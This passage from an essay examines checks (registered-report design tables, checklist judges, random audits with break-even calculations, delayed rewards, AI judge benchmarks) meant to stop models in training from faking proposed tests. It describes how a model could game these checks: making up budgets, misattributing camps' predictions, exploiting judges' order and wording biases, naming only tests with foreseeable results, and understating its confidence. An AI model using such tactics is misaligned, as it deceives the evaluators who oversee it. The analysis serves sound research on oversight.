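Nearly four years had passed by the time the medal arrived, and one commenter on Christiano's post had lost track of the models of the world that had produced the disagreement. A named test loses value if nobody remembers why its result mattered, so the list of updates Christiano wrote in advance was as useful as the odds. Because of that list, his supporters can't claim that gold was always irrelevant, and Yudkowsky's supporters can't claim that it settled the speed of AI progress.

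Christiano had wanted a bigger portfolio of bets because one yes-or-no result settles little, but a larger set of forecasts may not settle much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so three years of results gave almost no guidance on which group to trust about risks later this century. Opponents also barely converged in the institute's two-month collaboration on AI risk.

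These cases undermine the hope that naming a test will soon bring the camps together, but they do less to undermine the practice of naming tests. The consciousness experiment recorded failures that each theory's supporters now have to explain, and Christiano accepted that he had lost a small, definite amount of credit on the Olympiad forecast. Vague conclusions could not have produced either result. These gains depend on the camps committing to specific predictions, and even then, a modest update may take years.

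A rater who gave credit only for tests that settled a dispute would therefore mark down the Cogitate Consortium. A fairer rater would check whether the result matched what at least one reading had predicted, and whether a camp that rejected the result then made a new prediction. A vague test would usually fail even that standard, because both camps could claim success and neither would have a failed prediction to explain.

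## Checks and commitments that would expose faked tests

People who trust named tests and people who suspect them could both accept that naming a test is good evidence of honesty only when something backs it. That could be an independent check, a commitment to run the test, or a penalty for authors whose tests turn out to be bad.

In the earlier invented example, half of authors were candid. Once the other half named tests just as often, 60% of the time, readers could learn nothing about an author's candor from a named test. Suppose a check removes three-quarters of the other authors' tests and wrongly removes a tenth of the candid authors' tests. Of every 100 authors, 27 candid ones and an average of 7.5 others then have a test that passes, so a pass raises the chance that the author is candid from 50% to 78%.

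### What registered reports ask of authors

Scientists can already back a proposed test with a commitment by publishing a registered report. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers do the study. If the reviewers approve, the publisher agrees to accept the finished paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow their plan and interpret the evidence fairly.

Peer Community In (PCI) Registered Reports, a free reviewing service run by researchers, requires authors who test hypotheses with quantitative data to submit a design table. The left column below lists that table's headings, and the right column fills them in for the rewritten deception questions.

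| Heading in the PCI table | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did safety training remove the model's tendency to deceive? |
| Hypothesis | The trained model deceives on about 4% of the rewritten questions if A is right, and about 20% if B is right. As a check, it should take at least 90% of them for ordinary use. |
| Sampling plan | 400 rewritten questions, each asked once |
| Analysis plan | Count the deceptive answers and compare the rate with both predictions |
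| Rationale for deciding the sensitivity of the test for confirming or disconfirming the hypothesis | If the true rate is 20%, a sample of 400 will give a figure within 4 points of it about 95% of the time |
| Interpretation given different outcomes | Below 8% favours A, above 16% favours B, and anything between suggests that each is partly right |
| Theory that could be shown wrong by the outcomes | A, if the rate is high. B, if the rate is low and the model passed the check |

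Under the last heading, authors must make clear which theory the results could show to be "wrong, incomplete, or otherwise inadequate". Naming one theory is enough, so a researcher who had never heard of reading B could complete the table for reading A alone. To use the table for named tests, a developer would have to require an entry for each reading.

PCI also tells authors to list any test of an auxiliary assumption as a hypothesis. The teaching slides *Registered Reports* explain why, using an experiment on whether people who read a passage against free will then serve more hot sauce to someone who dislikes it. If they don't, the theory may be wrong, or the passage may not have changed anyone's belief in free will. The slides call a test poor if a false auxiliary assumption would explain a failed prediction as plausibly as a false theory would. The remedy is to measure belief in free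 will as well, and to decide in advance that the experiment counts only if the passage changed it. The 90% check in the table serves the same purpose for the rewritten questions.

Other rules discourage researchers from proposing a study for show. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, authors normally need funding in place before they submit, and reviewers assess whether the methods are feasible. If authors withdraw an approved study, PCI publishes the plan and their reason. Authors generally can't drop one awkward study from an approved set and publish the rest. But reviewers aren't allowed to consider whether a question is important or new, so these rules offer less protection against a test with an unsurprising result.

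The format does seem to change what authors report. *Registered Reports 2.0* (Chambers, 2021) cites two comparisons with ordinary papers. Across several fields, registered reports disconfirmed about 60% of their hypotheses, compared with about 12% in other papers. In psychology, the figures were 56% and 4%. However, researchers may choose the format when they already doubt a hypothesis, which would explain part of the gap. A trial that assigned the format at random could separate this selection from the effect of the format itself. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposes one, but no results appear to be available yet.

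These comparisons also cover the whole format, including the guarantee of publication. Nobody seems to have measured the separate effect of the design table or of its last column. Authors do find the process tolerable. In a small survey published on Cardiff University's *Registered Reports* site, 30 of 34 respondents thought PCI's reviewers and editors had about the right amount of power over their study's design, and 34 of 37 said they would submit to PCI again.

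A registered report commits researchers to a study they are about to run themselves, whereas an author who names a test at the end of a paper usually makes no such commitment. The first round of PCI's standard review also takes four to eight weeks, which is far too slow for scoring thousands of conclusions during training. A developer would need faster checks for most conclusions and could save the slower ones for a few.

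### Checks on the text

The easiest check is to require each proposed test to include a procedure, a budget and a numerical prediction from each reading. A judging model can look for these in seconds. "Observing the model over a longer period" fails because it includes no numbers. Retraining the model without any text about AI evaluations is harder to propose seriously once the author has to state its cost.

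The procedure has to specify the sample size. With only ten rewritten questions, the chance of exactly one deceptive answer is 28% if A is right and 27% if B is right, so that result would not help the camps decide between A and B.

A trained model can get round this check by making up the figures. It could put $500 beside a job that costs $5 million, or attribute to camp B a prediction that nobody in camp B holds. Requiring a derivation guards against empty naming better than requiring a number, but somebody still has to judge the derivation, and polished writing can make that harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later published. In a blinded review, experts found that the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The agents were weakest at turning a research direction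 into a concrete approach. Requiring a procedure therefore tests something models do badly, provided the checker looks past the presentation.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that checkers often give full credit for a criterion that an answer only partly meets. The checklist should therefore split "gives a procedure, a budget and each reading's prediction" into at least four items, with a separate item for each reading's prediction.

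A developer can also test the checklist against fakes before using it. With the method of Yang and colleagues, one model would write fakes that earn full marks, and another would revise the criteria until those fakes lost marks. Writing complete bad answers seems important, because rubrics made without that step picked the better of two answers 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% with it. But this method can only expose faults that the judge recognises, and a judge who doesn't know what a training run costs will not object to a false budget.

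The second check is for the developer to ask members of each camp whether they accept the prediction attributed to them, and to ask them separately because people who have heard the other side's answer may change their own. This takes a few minutes of several people's time. It should catch the proposal to ask the model whether deception is acceptable, since members of camp B would deny predicting that the model would defend deception. If they also say how much each outcome would change their views, the developer can calculate the test's value of discrimination, the amount by which it should narrow the camps' disagreement.

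Members of a camp may reject a fair prediction to avoid being exposed. Asking for their own number instead of a yes or no makes this harder to hide. A model could also learn to write predictions so wide that nobody objects, such as "below 15%" for A and "above 2%" for B, so the developer would have to reject ranges that overlap this much. Even a camp that accepts a prediction may not accept the result. The consciousness theorists preregistered their predictions and still blamed auxiliary assumptions afterward. It might help to ask each camp beforehand which excuses it would consider legitimate, because the author could then add checks for them.

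The third check is to have outsiders judge whether the outcome could be scored. One way would be to give two people outside the dispute the text of the test and some invented results, say 3%, 9% and 19%, and ask which reading each result favours. If their answers differ, the wording is too loose. This would catch vague tests that passed the earlier checks, including those that set no deadline for the result.

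An AI model might be good enough for this job. In the gene-network study, models interpreted informative results almost perfectly when they were given each explanation's correct prediction. But a test can be easy to score and still be worthless. Anyone can record whether a model says deception is acceptable, and anyone could score the retraining experiment if someone paid to run it. A sound test that nobody intends to run would still pass all three checks.

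### Running a random sample

An audit that runs some of the tests deals with that last case. If the rewritten questions are a good test, it doesn't matter whether the author meant to use them, because the auditor will use them. The developer should draw the sample at random after the model has submitted its conclusions, so the model can't save its good tests for the audit.

The social sciences offer a precedent. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of 274 positive claims from papers in 54 journals. The tests reproduced the original pattern with statistical significance for 151 claims (55%). Journals had published all of these claims, so reading a claim is evidently a poor substitute for testing it. The work was part of a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration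 Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which gives some idea of the effort required.

A failed replication doesn't show that the original author cheated, and auditors of named tests would need to be similarly careful. They could count a test as faked if nobody can carry out the procedure on roughly the stated budget, if the result can't be scored, or if a competent author would have known that both readings predicted the same outcome. They should not count a surprising result as a fault. Because a single run produces only one outcome, auditors would also have to examine what each reading predicted, and they would still miss some fakes.

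To estimate how many conclusions a developer would have to audit, suppose that honest conclusions are approved 70% of the time and faked ones 95%. The reward is 1 for approval, 0 for rejection and −1 for a detected fake. The developer audits a share *a* of approved conclusions, detects 60% of the fakes among those audited and never flags an honest test.

An honest conclusion earns 0.70 on average. A faked one would earn 0.95 without the audit, but each detection turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, a difference of 2. Its average is therefore:

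0.95 × (1 − 2 × 0.6 × *a*)

This falls to 0.70 when *a* is about 0.22, so the developer must audit about 22% of approved conclusions to remove the incentive to fake tests. For a training run with 10,000 approved conclusions, that would be about 2,200 audits.

If the audit detects a share *d* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest tests, the break-even rate is:

*a* = 0.25 / (2 × (0.95*d* − 0.70*f*))

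| Share of fakes detected | No honest tests flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| 30% | 44% | 58% | 86% |
| 15% | 88% | Not possible | Not possible |

Weak detection is a bigger problem here than occasional false alarms. If auditors detect fewer than about 13% of fakes, faking is still worthwhile even when they audit everything. Increasing the penalty from −1 to −4 would let the developer in the first calculation audit 9% of conclusions instead of 22%.

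False alarms cause another problem that the table leaves out. When the audit catches 60% of faked tests but also flags 20% of honest ones, an honest conclusion earns only 0.62 at the break-even rate. If a conclusion that names no test wins approval 65% of the time and escapes the audit, the model will learn to stop naming tests, and the audit will have eliminated honest tests along with the fakes.

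### Holding back part of the reward

The most demanding check is to delay part of the reward until results arrive. This should discourage authors from proposing tests that are infeasible or that nobody means to run, because those tests would never earn the rest of the reward. It also gives authors a reason to publish their materials, so that others can run the test.

But honest tests often go unrun too. At the invented rates used earlier, somebody runs 30% of candid authors' tests within five years and 5% of other authors' tests. If half the reward for an approved conclusion depends on somebody running its test in that time, honest conclusions earn 0.46 on average and faked ones still earn more, 0.50, because they are approved so much more often. To remove that advantage, the developer would have to make about 61% of the reward depend on the test being run.

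Five years is also far longer than a training run, so the company would probably have replaced the model that named the test before the result arrived. Delayed rewards therefore work better for human authors, or for tests that take days, than for a model in training.

Old disputes could let a developer score a model's proposed tests without waiting for new experiments. *IdeaTaste* gave its agents a snapshot of the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. A developer could similarly give a model an old result, ask for a test and score it against an experiment that has since been run. This would work only if the test were close enough to a real experiment and the model had not learned the outcome in training. A model that remembered the outcome could propose the right test without any skill or candour.

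### Whether judges could replace experiments

Audits would take much less work if a judge could recognise a bad test by reading it. The best evidence on this comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

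With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even the best score, 60%, is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models scored lower, down to 41%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck on a benchmark this small, but it gives a developer no reason to trust the model as a judge.

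The human figure also needs caution. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four scoring each proposal. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences agreed with those of others only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the analysis kept only strongly confident judgements. The 77% applies to a still narrower selection, in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. Experts can therefore agree about clear cases, but their agreement on an ordinary pair was little better than chance.

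Haste may explain part of this. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 more to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only one of the five models tested this way that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

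A trained author could easily exploit some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. An author who echoed the wording of the dispute might get credit from such a judge without improving the test. When given examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

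The audit formula gives a sense of how large these scores are, although they are not detection rates. If an auditor who only reads is right 60% of the time about faked and honest tests alike, faking loses its advantage once the auditor reads 43% of approved conclusions, but false alarms cut the average reward for honesty from 0.70 to 0.46. An auditor who is right 77% of the time would need to read only 22%, and the average reward for honesty would be 0.63. If the auditor guesses, faking keeps its advantage until the auditor reads every approved conclusion, at which point the average reward is zero for both faking and honesty.

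Judging whether a test separates two stated readings may be easier than judging which of two research projects is better, since it doesn't require an opinion about what matters. No benchmark seems to measure this ability. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels are reviewers' ratings of soundness, which are still opinions. Machines have done poorly where researchers have compared judgements with experiments. The Center for Open Science's *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research* describes a competition in which ten teams built algorithms to assess whether published findings would replicate, and the algorithms were not very effective in the first round.

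For now, judges are better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a budget is missing or whether a result could be scored, than to deciding which tests are good. To learn which tests are good, a developer still has to run some of them.

### Cheap tests and foreseeable results

Critics can object that audits favour tests that are quick and easy to run. A developer can rewrite 400 questions in a week, but can't spend five years following a model in use, and no audit can directly test whether today's safety training would work on a far more capable system. If tests that are impractical to audit earn no credit, the model will stop naming them, even when they address what the camps care about most. If they earn full credit without an audit, the model can include fake ones without being caught.

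Alignment research already leans towards what is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They chose failures that public benchmarks can already score. The agents did well, but we can infer little from that about questions without a benchmark. Rewards that depend on audits would push authors further towards what is easy to measure.

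A developer could audit a few expensive tests and raise the penalty for detected fakes to compensate. In the first calculation, if the developer can audit only 2% of such tests, the penalty would have to rise from 1 point to about 21. That equalises the averages, but training would probably be erratic, because the model would receive the penalty only about once for every 80 approved fakes. Any honest author whom the auditors wrongly flagged would also receive the large penalty.

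The developer might instead learn about the model by auditing the tests that take few resources to check. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, and suggests studying how AI systems' behaviour generalises from work that people can check well to work that they can't. If the audited tests hold up, the model's more resource-intensive tests deserve somewhat more trust. This inference fails if the model can tell which tests the developer is likely to audit and takes care only with those. Under reading B, the safety-trained model has the same weakness.

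The other objection is that a model may learn to name only tests whose results it can already predict. Auditors who penalise surprising results would encourage this, but even without that penalty, familiar experiments are less likely to go wrong during an audit. The resulting tests could be precise, practical to run and easy to score, and could separate A from B, while the model left out the answer, the most useful information it had.

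To address the human version of this problem, PCI grades each study by how much of the data its authors have already seen, and it refuses a study once they have begun to discover its likely conclusions. PCI relies heavily on what authors disclose, but a developer can record every experiment a model runs. If the model had tried the rewritten questions and found a rate of 18%, the log would include that experiment, and an auditor could compare the log with the paper.

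A log won't show whether a model predicted the result from general knowledge. To check, the developer could ask independent forecasters, or other models with the same information, to predict the outcome before the audit. If nearly all of them confidently expect 4%, the test deserves little credit as an open question, even if camp B sincerely predicts 20%. This method fails when the model can foresee results that the forecasters can't. The developer could then ask the model for its own forecast and reward accuracy, but if the model also earned credit for naming uncertain tests, it would have a reason to understate its confidence.
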